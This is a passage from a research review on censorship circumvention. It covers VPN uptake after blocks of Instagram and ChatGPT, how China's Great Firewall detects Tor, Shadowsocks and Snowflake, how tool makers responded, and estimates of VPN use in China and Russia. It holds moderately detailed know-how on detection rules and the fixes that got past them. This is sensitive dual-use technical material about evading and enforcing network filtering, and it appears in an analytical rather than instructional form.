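Hobbs and Roberts call what happened next a gateway effect, because a VPN installed for Instagram also opens other blocked sites. The rate at which people in mainland China created Twitter accounts rose more than sixfold on the day of the block. It didn't rise in Hong Kong, where the protests were taking place but Instagram wasn't blocked, so interest in the protests can't explain the increase. Almost 80 per cent of the accounts newcomers first followed belonged to entertainers, artists or athletes. The newcomers seldom mentioned Hong Kong politics on their first day, but by the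 second they did so about as often as established users. Views of Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, including those on the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, rose by around 160,000.

These figures are mostly consistent with the Beijing experiment, where students had YouTube and Twitter for 18 months and still ignored foreign newspapers. The 160,000 extra page views amount to one or two for every hundred of the 8 to 16 million people, so the great majority of Instagram users probably never looked at a political page either. But one or two per cent of such a large group is still a lot of people. Chen and Yang also couldn't see what their students read on Twitter, because the connection was encrypted, so they may have missed some political reading there.

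A crisis can also lead people to start circumventing censorship, even without a new block. *COVID-19 Increased Censorship Circumvention and Access to Sensitive Topics in China* (Chang, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) argues that people follow the news more closely in a crisis and then come across sensitive information unrelated to it. Their motive is a need for information, whereas after the Instagram block it was habit. Both motives can be present at once, as when VPN downloads surged in Russia in 2022 after the government invaded Ukraine and blocked Western social networks.

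Hobbs and Roberts expect the gateway effect to be strongest when a block is sudden and people have no good replacement for what they lost. A censor can avoid it by blocking a service before it becomes popular, or by gradually slowing it down while a domestic competitor grows. China never let ChatGPT come into everyday legal use, so it never had to end such use. If a state has let a foreign assistant spread through schools and offices, blocking it may also lead millions of people to learn to use a VPN, a drawback for the state that the blocking inequality leaves out.

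The surge also depended on VPNs being easy to get. In 2014 a Chinese iPhone user could install one from the app store within minutes. If a government has already had the stores remove VPN apps, fewer people will start using them, however much they miss the blocked service.

### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

The first well-measured loss of access to an AI service happened in Italy, a democracy. On 31 March 2023 the country's data protection authority announced a ban on ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI blocked Italian users until 28 April. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared Italy with other European countries in the days before and after the ban.

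On the first working day of the ban, Google searches about VPNs in Italy were 52.2 points higher than Kreitmeir and Raschky estimate they would have been without it. These are points on Google's relative index, which measures searches on a topic against all searches in the country, so they don't mean that 52 per cent more people searched. The effect faded over the next three days and averaged 20.6 points for the week. Kreitmeir and Raschky interpret the rise as people looking for a way round the ban and finding one.

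They also found about 10 per cent more users of Tor bridges and took it as further evidence of circumvention. This evidence is weaker, because a bridge gives no advantage over ordinary Tor when the company itself is refusing service. A bridge hides from the local network that somebody is using Tor, but OpenAI's servers see only the address of the last relay in the chain, which is the same kind of address with or without a bridge. The number of ordinary Tor users barely changed. The usefulness of bridges for reaching ChatGPT is unlikely to explain why more Italians used them that week.

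The best-known result comes from Kreitmeir and Raschky, who followed about 8,200 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France and counted their releases (finished versions of a program that others can download). In the first two working days of the ban, Italian developers who listed an employer or other organisation were about half as likely to publish a release as the comparison with Austria and France would predict. By the middle of that week, the difference was gone.

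The halving amounts to roughly two dozen fewer developer-days with a release. The Italian sample had fewer than a thousand developers, and on an average day only about 2.4 per cent of these developers publish a release. Broader measures of coding activity showed no clear change, and neither did developers without a listed organisation. The recovery is consistent with people losing two days to setting up VPNs, but nobody observed them doing so. Some may instead have postponed a release until they had checked the code by hand, or used a different tool.

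At most, Italy shows how quickly people get around a ban when doing so is safe and easy. VPNs were legal and plentiful, the police weren't interested in people who used them, and everyone could expect the ban to end. Iranians and Russians have none of these advantages. The Italian case is better evidence of motive, because ChatGPT was only four months old and some people already missed it enough to look for a way back on the first Monday after the ban.

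### Scientists in countries without ChatGPT

A longer test covers countries where OpenAI never offered ChatGPT. *Where there's a will there's a way* (Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, 2024) looked for traces of ChatGPT in the summaries of preprints, the papers that scientists post online before a journal accepts them. Early versions of ChatGPT overused certain words, such as "delve" and "intricate". The researchers had it polish thousands of summaries written before its launch, then trained software to tell the polished versions from the originals. They ran this software on about 340,000 preprints, dating from before ChatGPT's launch to March 2024.

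By August 2023 the classifier flagged about 22 per cent of preprints from China and 11 per cent from countries where ChatGPT was legally available. Bao and colleagues summarise the gap between restricted and permitted countries as 7.7 per cent, but their regressions show that they mean percentage points. If use in permitted countries was 11 per cent, an increase of 7.7 per cent would bring it to only about 12, while 7.7 points would bring it to nearly 19. The size of the gap also varied a good deal between fields and over time:

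| Preprints compared | Gap in the first ten weeks | Gap over the whole period |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and medicine | 0.0 points | +7.9 points |
| Computing, physics, mathematics and related fields | −2.1 points | +2.2 points |
| All fields, only Asian countries where English is not an official language | −0.7 points | +2.2 points |

A positive number means more use in the restricted countries. None of the differences in the first ten weeks is statistically clear, but all those over the whole period are. The restrictions had therefore produced no clear gap even in those early weeks, when ChatGPT had no major public competitor and the classifier could hardly have been detecting anything else. Bao and colleagues describe a market that soon sold ready-made accounts, foreign phone numbers and access through proxies. China's use was also already higher before Baidu's Ernie Bot, the first major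 legal Chinese chatbot, opened to the public at the end of August 2023.

Bao and colleagues conclude that the restrictions were ineffective in science, but the evidence supports only the claim that they didn't keep use below the level in permitted countries. Chinese scientists have a strong reason to want help with English, so they might have used ChatGPT more without the restrictions. The comparison within Asia is meant to account for this, but it works only if a biologist in Seoul and one in Shanghai want the same amount of help, which nobody measured.

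Polishing a summary also takes very little access. One account can serve a whole laboratory, and a researcher may need it for an hour every few months. Scientists in China had probably solved much of the access problem already, since they need a circumvention tool to use Google Scholar. These conditions don't apply to someone without a VPN who wants to talk to an assistant every day about things the state doesn't want them to discuss.

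Both AI studies also reflect conditions in early 2023, when ChatGPT was the only good chatbot. A scientist in Shanghai who wants smoother English can now get it from a domestic model without breaking any rule. The studies show that people will go to some trouble for a useful assistant that has no substitute, but not how much trouble they would take for a foreign assistant whose main advantages are that it answers political questions and keeps no logs.

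### Wanting an assistant and wanting banned news

An AI assistant is more like Google than like the *New York Times*. In Beijing, about 40 per cent of students took up and actively used free access to blocked sites such as Google and YouTube, even though China had its own search engines and video sites. Almost none of them read foreign news. This suggests that a free, fast and reliable foreign assistant could attract a sizeable minority of students even where domestic ones exist. It would need to be free at first, because hardly anyone in the control group would pay $4.50 a month for a tool they had never tried. Nearly a quarter of the encouraged students would pay that after using it.

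People who start using an assistant may not use it to learn what the state hides. The students could open a blocked newspaper with one click and rarely did. A chatbot makes looking things up even easier, because someone who already uses it for homework can ask about the Panama Papers in the same window. But they still have to ask, and someone who has never heard of the Panama Papers won't. An assistant might mention a censored fact while answering a different question, such as one about a company's owners, which could have some of the same effect as the quizzes. It is unclear whether this would happen often enough to matter.

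Privacy seems to be a weak reason to start. The Beijing students used a tool that they knew was recording every site they visited, including sites they would not have wanted their families to see. They trusted the researchers' promise of anonymity, and they might have behaved differently if the state had kept the records. Still, people in these studies started because the tools were useful, and the desire for privacy had little visible effect. A developer of private inference would have to attract users with a useful tool and include the privacy as part of it.

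Interest in circumvention jumped within a day of the blocks on Instagram and ChatGPT, and a VPN could meet that demand because it takes a minute to install. An AI model that runs on a person's own device is a much larger download, and in a shutdown it may be impossible to get just when people first want it. Such models would have to spread before a block or shutdown, when the evidence from Beijing suggests that few people feel a need for them. Bundling a model with an app that people already want, such as a translator or a study aid, would avoid having to persuade them in advance.

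A direct test could follow the Beijing design. Researchers would randomly give people either a censored or an uncensored assistant of the same quality and, for a few weeks, pay half of each group to ask about events that domestic media leave out. They would then measure how many of the paid participants keep asking after the payments stop.

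## Network measurements of the contest between detection and disguise

A VPN that someone installs to get back onto Instagram is useful only until the censor blocks it. In the earlier illustration of how tools spread, where each user recruited 0.2 others a month, a tool had to work for more than five months to keep spreading. Network measurements can show whether real tools last that long, because they record when a tool was blocked and when it was repaired.

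### How researchers detect a block

The most direct way to measure blocking is to put a computer on each side of the firewall and compare what one sends with what the other receives. Wu, Sippe and colleagues (2023), in *How the Great Firewall of China Detects and Blocks Fully Encrypted Traffic*, rented servers in Beijing and San Francisco and recorded the traffic at both ends. If a packet left Beijing and never arrived, something on the way had dropped it. The firewall cut only about 26 per cent of the connections that broke its rules, apparently at random, so a single test would usually have missed the blocking. The researchers therefore repeated each test up to 25 times, which reduces the chance of missing a block to about 1 in 2,000. Their Chinese servers were all in Beijing, in the data centres of two cloud companies, and a home or mobile connection elsewhere might meet different filters.

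A test can also miss blocking by checking the wrong stage of a connection. In *Detecting Censor Detection*, Fifield, Tsai and Zhong (2017) tried to connect to Tor bridges from sites in several countries and recorded whether each connection opened. This works in China, where the firewall stops the connection from opening. In Kazakhstan the connection opened normally but Tor still didn't work, because the censor acted at a later stage. Their Iranian site showed no blocking, but they point out that the test could have missed blocking like Kazakhstan's.

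Few researchers can rent a server in every country they want to study. The measurement platform OONI instead uses software that volunteers run on their own connections, and another platform, ICLab, relies heavily on VPN servers. Both agreed to test the same bridges as Fifield and colleagues. OONI's data covered 55 countries, but both platforms ran their tests once a day, while Fifield and colleagues' own machines ran them every 20 minutes. A daily test can't show at what hour a block began, and it will probably miss a firewall failure that lasts an afternoon.

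Leaks provide evidence from inside the censor's equipment. *SoK* (Tschantz, Afroz and colleagues, 2016) reports that, according to leaked logs, Syria's filters in 2011 blocked fewer than 2 per cent of requests to the Tor network but heavily blocked Hotspot Shield, a commercial VPN. Those rates would be hard to measure from outside. More recently, code leaked from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company with ties to the Great Firewall. Hussain and colleagues report that the code identifies circumvention tools by the sizes and directions of their packets, and that Geedge has exported its products to Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar, among others. The code doesn't show which of the equipment's functions each customer has switched on.

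Much of the history of blocking comes from complaints. Tschantz and colleagues searched 747 blog posts and 13,337 bug reports from the Tor Project for signs of blocking. The developers of most other tools publish far less, so the record is much fuller for Tor than for the commercial VPNs that more people use. Some blocking also never produces a clear complaint. *A Survey of Internet Censorship and its Measurement* (Wendzel, Volpert and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes censors that show users a notice from those that return misleading errors, which look like an ordinary fault.

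### Finding the servers

China started by blocking Tor's website in 2008, and in late 2009 it blocked the addresses of Tor's public relays. Tor's developers had expected this and had prepared unlisted relays called bridges two years earlier. The censor then requested bridges as a user would, first through Tor's website and later by email, and blocked the ones it received.

Tor Browser also comes with a few default bridges, whose addresses anyone can read in its source code. An earlier study had found that more than 90 per cent of bridge users relied on them. In theory, a censor should block these bridges at once. Fifield and Tsai (2016), in *Censors' Delay in Blocking Circumvention Proxies*, tested this for about five months by trying to reach each new default bridge every 20 minutes from the United States, China and Iran. The American site was a control, since a bridge that also failed there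 was down rather than blocked.

China took 7, 2, 18, 11 and 36 days after release to block the five batches of new bridges. It blocked every bridge in a batch within the same 20 minutes, which suggests that somebody loaded a list into the firewall. One batch had been visible in Tor's public bug tracker for 57 days when China blocked it. During the test, China never blocked four other bridges that appeared only in Tor's Android app. Fifield and Tsai infer that the censors looked for bridges only in public releases of Tor Browser, using a partly manual process.

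Around October 2016, the firewall began blocking new bridges as soon as Tor's developers added them to the source code, before any user had the release. This required no new detection technology, because the addresses had always been public. Tor kept adding addresses, which had given users days or weeks of access earlier in 2016 but gave them none once the censor was reading the code.

The firewall responds much faster to a popular tool. VPN Gate, a network of volunteer servers, launched in March 2013 and quickly attracted over 5,000 users in China. The firewall blocked VPN Gate's central directory after three days, and a day later it began automatically collecting the server list and blocking the servers on it. The operators identified and blocked the address of the collecting machine, so the firewall switched to collecting from many addresses. The operators then mixed unrelated addresses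 into the list so that the firewall would block innocent servers, but within another six days it was checking each server before blocking it.

New addresses have become cheaper since then. *CensorLess* (Kang, Sheffey and colleagues, 2026) runs proxies as short-lived programs on Amazon's cloud, where their addresses change automatically, and 300 proxies cost less than $3.50 a day. A blocklist of individual addresses therefore goes out of date quickly, but all 300 proxies still depend on one company's cloud.

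### Fingerprints and probes

A censor that can't list the servers can look for something distinctive in the traffic. In January 2011, Iran identified Tor by a number the software used when agreeing on encryption keys, and in September by the unusual lifetime of its security certificates. Tor's developers removed each difference within the same month by making Tor look more like an ordinary web server. By October 2011, China was recognising Tor from the list of encryption methods its software offered. The developers did not change that list to match Firefox's until June 2012.

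China's firewall combined this fingerprint with active probing, blocking any suspected server that responded as a Tor server would. *How China Is Blocking Tor* (2012) showed that these blocks could be reversed. The researchers got two bridges blocked, then made one refuse all connections except their own. About 12 hours later, that bridge was reachable from China again, while the other stayed blocked. The firewall seems to have been rechecking its list and dropping servers that no longer answered.

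Disguising traffic to avoid fingerprinting did not protect servers from active probing. By July 2013, China's firewall was probing for obfs2 and obfs3, two early disguises for Tor, which led to probe-resistant designs such as obfs4. China began probing suspected Shadowsocks servers in May 2019, and the tools' developers changed how their servers respond to unknown clients. By September 2020, users' servers were staying unblocked, and this lasted for about 14 months. Kang and colleagues describe China as the only country known to use active probing, so tools elsewhere may have defences they don't yet need.

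### China's rule for traffic that looks random

On 6 November 2021, two days before a major Communist Party meeting, people in China reported that their Shadowsocks servers had stopped working. Wu, Sippe and colleagues later found that in more than 99 per cent of their tests, the firewall blocked a connection based only on the first packet of data, without probing the server.

To find the rule, the researchers sent 256 packets, each a different byte repeated 100 times. A byte is eight bits, each a one or a zero. Forty of the packets triggered blocking, and all forty used bytes with exactly four ones. The other 30 bytes with four ones stand for readable characters, such as letters, and did not trigger blocking. This suggested that the firewall blocked data that was half ones, as encrypted data tends to be, but exempted readable text.

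Further tests showed that the firewall let a connection through if its first packet averaged at most 3.4 ones per byte, or at least 4.6. Chrome's opening message to a secure website averages 1.56. The firewall also let through packets with enough readable text and packets that began like ordinary web traffic. It blocked whatever was left over, so it didn't need to recognise Shadowsocks.

The researchers then applied the same rules, without blocking anything, to 1.7 billion connections at the University of Colorado. The rules would have blocked 0.6 per cent of them, the false-alarm rate used in the earlier base-rate example. The damage in China was probably much smaller. A scan of 5.5 million addresses found that 98 per cent were unaffected, and the rest belonged mostly to companies that rent out the kind of servers proxies run on. The firewall also cut only a quarter of the offending connections,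 which reduced the damage further. After cutting a connection, it blocked the user from that server for up to three minutes, which made up for some of the connections it missed.

Wu, Sippe and colleagues sent a first remedy to tool developers on 13 January 2022, about ten weeks after the blocking began. The user's software started each connection with a few bytes that met one of the exemptions, and the servers needed no change. Developers of three tools had added it by the next day. The researchers called it a stopgap because the censor could defeat it by ignoring the first few bytes, but it still worked in February 2023. One provider reported that a version of the remedy took its Iranian service from completely blocked to 850,000 daily users. A later talk with the same title, *How the Great Firewall of China Detects and Blocks Fully Encrypted Traffic*, dates the end of this real-time blocking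 to 15 March 2023, though nobody outside the censor knows why it stopped.

By then China had turned to blocking tunnels that look like ordinary web encryption, starting in October 2022. Developers have since added patches for each fingerprint, mostly padding, which can't hide a tunnel's large bursts and long pauses. Wu and colleagues, who developed obfsgen, note that obfs4's optional random delays made its timing easier to recognise.

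| Censor's step | Tool makers' answer | Time between |
|---|---|---|
| China blocks Tor's public relays, late 2009 | Unlisted bridges | None, as they were ready in 2007 |
| Iran recognises Tor's key exchange, January 2011 | Copy a common web server | Under a month |
| China recognises Tor's list of encryption methods, October 2011 | Copy Firefox's list | About 8 months |
| China probes Shadowsocks servers, May 2019 | Servers that give little away | About 16 months |
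| China blocks random-looking traffic, November 2021 | Start with bytes the rule exempts | About 10 weeks |
| China blocks TLS-based tunnels, October 2022 | Padding, then prototypes that reshape traffic | No full answer after four years |

In two of these rounds the fix then worked for more than a year, well beyond the five months in the illustration. But users first had to wait for it. Someone whose tool fails in November may have given up on it before the fix arrives in January, and the most casual users are the most likely to do so.

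### Real censors and imagined ones

Many academic designs assume a much more sophisticated opponent than the censors seen in practice. Tschantz and colleagues compared 55 tools, proposals and evaluations with what censors had actually done. Researchers concentrated on hiding traffic once it was flowing, while censors mostly attacked the steps by which users found a server and connected to it. Censors preferred simple pattern checks or probes to the complex analysis of live traffic that researchers worried about. They also avoided methods that might wrongly flag permitted connections whenever the network lost a few packets. Only four of the measurement papers that Tschantz and colleagues found had examined how censors block circumvention tools.

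The 2021 rules fit this description well. They took little computation, looked only at the first packet, and passed up most possible blocks to avoid mistakes. The later blocking of TLS tunnels and the Geedge code fit less well, because both suggest that censors now use the packet patterns that seemed an academic concern in 2016, so a design that looked premature then may now be needed. That doesn't mean censors have dropped simpler methods, which still work against a perfectly disguised tool if its addresses are in the source code.

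### Snowflake and Russia

Snowflake is designed to have too many addresses for a censor to list. A central service called a broker pairs each user with one of over 100,000 volunteers, most of whom run a browser extension or a phone app. In *Evaluating Practical Enumeration and Blocking Attacks on the Snowflake Circumvention System*, Chen, Bocovich and colleagues (2026) imitated a censor by repeatedly asking the real broker for a volunteer. Over 48 days in May and June 2025, two slow test clients collected more than 21,000 addresses.

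The list went out of date fairly slowly. A list frozen on one day covered 79 per cent of the volunteers seen the next day and about 65 per cent of those seen two weeks later. The broker also favors stable volunteers with spare capacity, so a censor learns the most useful addresses early. By late June, a user whose government had blocked every address the researchers had seen would have needed about 25 retries to connect. Chen and colleagues consider this manageable. At three seconds per retry, as in their simulation, connecting would take about 75 seconds, which might deter casual users but not determined ones.

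Blocking whole networks works much better. If the censor blocked every network in which the researchers had found a volunteer, users would need between 1,300 and 3,000 retries, or one to two and a half hours. The busiest 1 per cent of these networks held about 30 per cent of the volunteers and none of the world's 100 most popular websites. This is because most volunteers are at home, nearly half of them in Germany, and popular websites don't run on home broadband. Blocking these networks might considerably disrupt video calls and games between homes, but Chen and colleagues didn't measure this.

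The test was still running when demand from Iran began to surge in June 2025, and the number of volunteers the researchers could see fell from 2,210 to 1,369 in three days. Home volunteers can often help only one person at a time, so they were probably busy, and the broker was left offering larger servers in data centres, which a censor would most like to find. The researchers ended the test early to avoid adding to the load. Snowflake's maintainers have since adopted changes to the broker that the study recommended.

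Russia's blocking is harder to assess. Its centrally controlled filters began blocking tunnelling protocols in 2021, and earlier reports cited by Hussain and colleagues suggest that it has used traffic patterns to do so. The filters are close to users, within two network steps for 70 per cent of the connections behind them in one study. In 2026 the state has been blocking VPNs on a large scale and has set aside money for a filter that uses machine learning. But the budget shows only what the state intends to buy, and an official count of blocked VPNs doesn't show how many connections fail. A service can lose most of its servers and recover within a day, and blocking one large VPN disrupts more connections than blocking fifty that hardly anybody used. To measure the new filter's effect, researchers would have to send the same disguised traffic from many Russian networks before and after the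 filter came into use. They would also have to send ordinary traffic to count how often the filter blocks it by mistake.

### When both sides use machine learning

Obfsgen and CenShaper, described earlier, generate realistic traffic patterns for circumvention tools. CenShaper has each proxy imitate a real website's server. Hussain and colleagues tested how much studying one proxy would help a censor detect others. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, their best classifier caught 8.5 per cent of the generated patterns when its training data included nothing from the imitated website, 29 per cent when it included other servers of the same site, and 56 per cent when it included imitations of the same server.

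The censor therefore has to keep collecting examples, which it can do by becoming a customer. The tool maker has to keep choosing new servers to imitate, but imitating most busy servers takes only about 160 recorded connections and no retraining. That favors the tool maker, as long as the proxies don't all imitate websites from the same short list.

The censor has better data on normal traffic than researchers do. Hussain and colleagues learned what normal traffic looks like from about 12 million connections at a regional American internet provider, and the obfsgen team used traffic from a university campus. A censor in Tehran or Moscow compares a tool's traffic with the country's own, which it can record in any quantity. Even an accurate imitation of a website could stand out in Iran if nobody there visits that site. But the censor has to run its detector on a whole country's traffic, while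 each user's disguise only has to handle that user's traffic.

AI could also speed up the contest. Most of the ten weeks in 2021 and 2022 went on working out the firewall's rules and a remedy, and the programming took about a day. AI that designed the tests and wrote the code would shorten this, although the tests would still have to wait out the firewall's three-minute blocks. But a censor could also use AI to change its rules more often. A new rule takes effect for everybody at once, while a repair reaches users only as they update, and their app store may no longer carry the tool. A faster contest would therefore help the censor, unless tools can change their disguise without a new installation. CenShaper is designed to allow this, with the disguise in a separate module that providers can update remotely.

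Generative disguise seems likely to help tool makers hide individual connections, at least for a while, but Snowflake shows that a patient censor can collect addresses with few resources and no machine learning.

### Where disguise stops working

In all these cases, the network let most foreign traffic through. How much an allowlist changes the problem depends on what it allows.

| What the rule approves | Example | What a disguise can do |
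|---|---|---|
| Certain ports (numbered channels on a server) | Tunisia, 2009 | Use an approved port |
| Certain protocols | Iran before the 2013 election | Look like an approved protocol |
| Certain destinations | Russia's register of services for shutdowns | Very little, unless a relay runs at an approved address |
| Certain users | Iran's tiered access, 2026 | Nothing for a person without approval |

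Tunisia's list of permitted ports barely affected Tor, because relays that used those ports stayed reachable. Iran's 2013 rule was stricter. Researchers found that ordinary encrypted file transfers ran at about 15 per cent of their normal speed, and that transfers disguised as random data slowed almost to zero after about a minute. China's 2021 rule also allowed certain kinds of traffic and blocked the rest, and tool makers got past it by adding a few familiar bytes.

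When a network allows traffic only to approved destinations, it drops traffic to any other foreign server, however ordinary that traffic looks. The tool then needs a relay inside an approved service. If the approved services are domestic banks and state media, the police could easily reach whoever runs the relay.

Iran's blackout of about 88 days in 2026 cut off most people's foreign connections altogether. Approved users who had paid for fuller access could share it with others, but the state knows who they are and would easily notice one person's line carrying the traffic of twenty. Better disguise doesn't help until some foreign traffic returns, so getting through depends on trust between people or on a link the state doesn't control, such as a satellite terminal.

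### What an AI tool exposes to the network

A hosted AI service, even one that uses private inference, is easy to find because its app contacts the same few domain names every time someone uses it. If the app has a built-in list of spare addresses, the censor can read them from it, as China did with Tor's default bridges. The censor can also collect addresses that are handed out one at a time by asking for them repeatedly, as Chen and colleagues did. Hosting also matters, because in 2022 the Great Firewall applied its rule for random-looking traffic to companies that rent out small servers but not to the large delivery networks Cloudflare and Akamai. A small private AI project on a rented server would therefore have been watched more closely than one on those networks.

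A text assistant's traffic is unusually easy to disguise because a question and its answer come to a few kilobytes, less than most photographs. Tunnels that pad heavily or send on a fixed schedule make video frustrating, but a chatbot's user would hardly notice the delay. A text-only assistant could therefore use channels that are too slow for a general-purpose VPN. The tunnel would still have to hide the steady run of small packets produced when a chatbot sends its answer a few words at a time.

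A model on the user's own device has the opposite pattern, with one large transfer and then no further traffic. A 2-gigabyte model would take about 32 hours to download at the speed to which Russia slowed Twitter in 2021. The censor can identify the site that hosts the file, but the download happens only once, and afterwards people can pass the file to each other on a memory card.

Updates bring back some of the exposure, because an app that checks for a new version every morning reveals on the network that it is installed. A cautious developer would let users turn the check off or deliver updates with those of an ordinary program. Without updates, the model keeps working but lacks information about recent events. If it searches the web to make up for this, each search is foreign traffic that the censor can see and block.

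## Traffic logs, downloads and polls: how many people use the tools

Network tests can show whether a tool gets past the censor, but not how many people use it. Estimates for China range from 3 to 30 per cent of internet users. The most detailed recent evidence comes from the leaked files of Geedge Networks, which include weekly reports on internet traffic in Xinjiang, the north-western region where many Uyghurs live.

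### What Geedge counted in Xinjiang

In 2022 and 2023 Geedge ran a field test in Xinjiang on the networks of China's three big internet providers. *Behind the Great Firewall* (Batke and Edelson, 2026) analyses Geedge's reports on two of them, China Unicom and China Mobile, for January to July 2023. The reports cover only traffic that crossed the region's border, either to the rest of China or abroad. Foreign traffic averaged just over 4 per cent of that traffic and never reached 6 per cent.

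Geedge also counted the internet addresses that connected to each of a list of foreign apps, most of which China blocked. Google had the most, at about 48,000 on an average day. Batke and Edelson used only this number, because anybody who takes the trouble to get a VPN probably visits several sites, and adding the apps together would count that person repeatedly. For a minimum, they doubled the number to allow for the missing provider and rounded up to 100,000 people, or 0.4 per cent of the region's 25 million residents. For a maximum, they treated all foreign traffic as VPN traffic, which gives 4 per cent. They concluded that the true share of users was in the low single digits.

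Both limits are uncertain. A black-market VPN hides where its traffic is going, so Geedge could not see its users connecting to Google. It could see a connection only if the user had a state-approved VPN, which the authorities can monitor, or if the firewall had failed to block the connection. Batke and Edelson suspect that most of the Google connections failed, because the average was 1.7 megabytes per address per day, less than a single search uses. If only a quarter of them worked, the users Geedge could see would make up about 0.1 per cent of residents. That figure leaves out customers of the underground airports, who cannot be counted from the reports.

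The maximum is a share of traffic, and the share of people using VPNs could be higher. If VPN users sent a fifth of their own traffic abroad and otherwise used as much data as their neighbours, 4 per cent of the traffic could come from 20 per cent of the people. And if an airport sent its customers through a relay in another Chinese province first, Geedge would have recorded their traffic as domestic. But plenty of foreign traffic needs no VPN, because China didn't block every foreign service, and this lowers the estimate. "Low single digits" is therefore a reasonable judgement rather than a measurement.

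Xinjiang is also an unusual place to measure VPN use, because the authorities there have severely punished people merely for having WhatsApp on their phones, and many residents wouldn't dare to use a VPN. Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report* (2026) calls this a significant limit on how far the findings apply elsewhere. Batke and Edelson respond that the firewall worked much the same way across the country at the time, so fear accounts for the difference in VPN use. Even if the rate in the rest of China were two or three times Xinjiang's, it would probably still be below 10 per cent. The rate may have changed since 2023, as Chinascope's *Documents on China's Crackdown on Cross-Border Internet Access and VPN Use* describes reports of a new and unusually coordinated campaign in April 2026.

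The listed foreign apps usually made up less than 1 per cent of foreign traffic, which is less than 0.04 per cent of all the traffic Geedge recorded. But in late May and early June 2023, around the anniversary of the Tiananmen massacre, the number of WhatsApp users on China Unicom rose by several orders of magnitude within a few weeks, though even at its peak WhatsApp made up only about 0.1 per cent of the traffic. Batke and Edelson guess that a new circumvention tool briefly worked or that a change to the filters let WhatsApp through. They take the spike as a sign of latent demand. If the count is right, many people in the most closely watched part of China opened a forbidden messenger as soon as it worked, so they still wanted to use it despite any fear or any satisfaction with WeChat, China's dominant messenger. But the spike appeared mainly at one provider, and it could also have come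 from another service that Geedge had mislabelled as WhatsApp.

### Older Chinese estimates and app-store counts

Estimates from 2015 and 2018 put the share of Chinese internet users with a circumvention tool at about 30 per cent, and one from 2022 put it at about 3 per cent. Batke and Edelson warn in *Evading the Locknet* that such figures often come from small samples, online surveys, or sources that don't explain their method. The 2015 figure seems too high given Chen and Yang's experiment in Beijing, which began that year. Only 18 per cent of their students already used a circumvention tool. Most of the students attended an elite university, so the national rate is unlikely to have been higher.

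Use probably fell after China began a crackdown on VPNs in 2017, though by less than the drop from 30 to 3 per cent implies. Lantern, a free circumvention tool, had more than 4 million monthly users in China at the start of 2023 and fewer than half a million two years later. Some of the users it lost may have moved to "airports", as paid proxy services are known in China. Even at the start of 2023, Lantern reached only about 0.4 per cent of China's more than one billion internet users.

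App-store downloads make Chinese use look even smaller. Cybernews, a technology news site, counted downloads of the 50 most popular VPN apps in 106 countries and ranked China last. TechRound puts the Chinese rate for 2025 at 0.02 per cent of the population. The low figure mostly reflects which stores the researchers could count. Google Play doesn't operate in mainland China, and Apple's Chinese store is heavily restricted. TechRadar's *China ranks last in VPN adoption globally* explains that the count leaves out anyone who gets a VPN from a provider's website, a Chinese Android store or an Apple account registered abroad. It also leaves out small providers, including most airports.

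### Russia's downloads

Russia's app stores stayed much more open, so download counts there include more of the people who use VPNs, but the published figures still disagree. Anda Bologa, writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank, reports that VPN downloads rose from 12.6 million in 2021 to 33.5 million in 2022. On one day in March 2022, installations reached more than a hundred times their normal level. Mikhail Komin, in another CEPA article, describes the rise over the year as tenfold, but by Bologa's figures it was less than threefold. Bologa equates the 2022 downloads with almost 23 per cent of the population, while Cybernews's figure for the same year is 43.2 per cent.

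In all of these percentages, each download counts as one person. Many Russians keep several VPNs as backups, according to *As Kremlin Cuts Off the Internet, VPNs Become a Way of Life* (2026), an article in The Moscow Times. A social media marketer in Sakha, in the Far East, told the paper that she downloads a new VPN about every six months, when the old one gets blocked. Downloads therefore rise when VPNs get blocked, even if nobody new starts using them.

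Downloads can also fall while use grows. Cybernews's download rate for Russia dropped from 23.06 per cent in 2024 to 10.78 per cent in 2025, while polls showed more people using VPNs. Someone whose VPN keeps working has no reason to download another, and Apple had removed more than 100 VPN apps from its Russian store. Downloads then jumped again. Meduza's *Kommersant reports Russian users downloaded VPN apps 9.2 million times in March* (2026) puts Google Play downloads that month at 14 times the figure for a year earlier. Over the full year, Russians downloaded VPN apps from Google Play 35.7 million times. The five most popular apps had 7.3 million active users at the end of 2025, before most of those downloads.

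The earlier illustration of how tools spread treated people as lost once their tool stopped working, which leaves out people like the marketer. Each of her VPNs may last only six months, but she has replaced several and still uses one.

### What Russians tell pollsters

The best-documented poll is Levada Center's *Problems with access to Internet resources and using VPN* (2025). Levada, an independent Russian pollster, interviewed 1,615 adults in their homes in March 2025. It found that 20 per cent used a VPN regularly and 16 per cent sometimes, while 32 per cent had never heard of VPNs. The margin of error is at most 3.4 percentage points.

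Bologa writes that about 41 per cent of Russian internet users relied on VPNs in 2025, but does not name a poll. The figure may come from the same survey as Levada's 36 per cent of adults, which would equal 41 per cent of internet users if 88 per cent of adults were online. That share is plausible, since *The Great Russian Firewall* (Domańska and Chawryło, 2025) reports that 84 per cent of Russians go online daily and about 94 per cent go online at all. The match could still be a coincidence.

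Newer figures come from two polls and a model. *How Do Russians View Internet Blocking—and Do They Use VPNs?* (2026) presents a phone survey by the Anti-Corruption Foundation (ACF), the opposition group that Alexei Navalny founded. Kolomychenko (2026), in *Kremlin Struggles to Solve a VPN Problem of Its Own Making*, cites a poll by the independent company Russian Field. Komin cites a model from the ZaTelekom project that estimates the number of users from internet searches.

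| Reported by | Date | Result | Who or what it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levada Center | March 2025 | 36% use a VPN | Adults, interviewed at home |
| The Moscow Times | 2025 | 46% have used one at least once | Institute of Social Marketing survey |
| ACF | March 2026 | 13% regularly, 27% occasionally | National phone survey |
| Kolomychenko | April 2026 | Over 50% | Ages 18 to 45 only |
| CEPA | April 2026 | Up to 66 million people, over 45% | Whole population, modelled from searches |

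The polls agree fairly well after allowing for differences in who they cover. ACF found slightly more users than Levada had a year earlier but fewer regular users, and the two asked in different ways, so the polls don't establish a trend. Komin's statement that 30 to 40 per cent of Russians use VPNs regularly fits either poll only if "regularly" includes occasional users.

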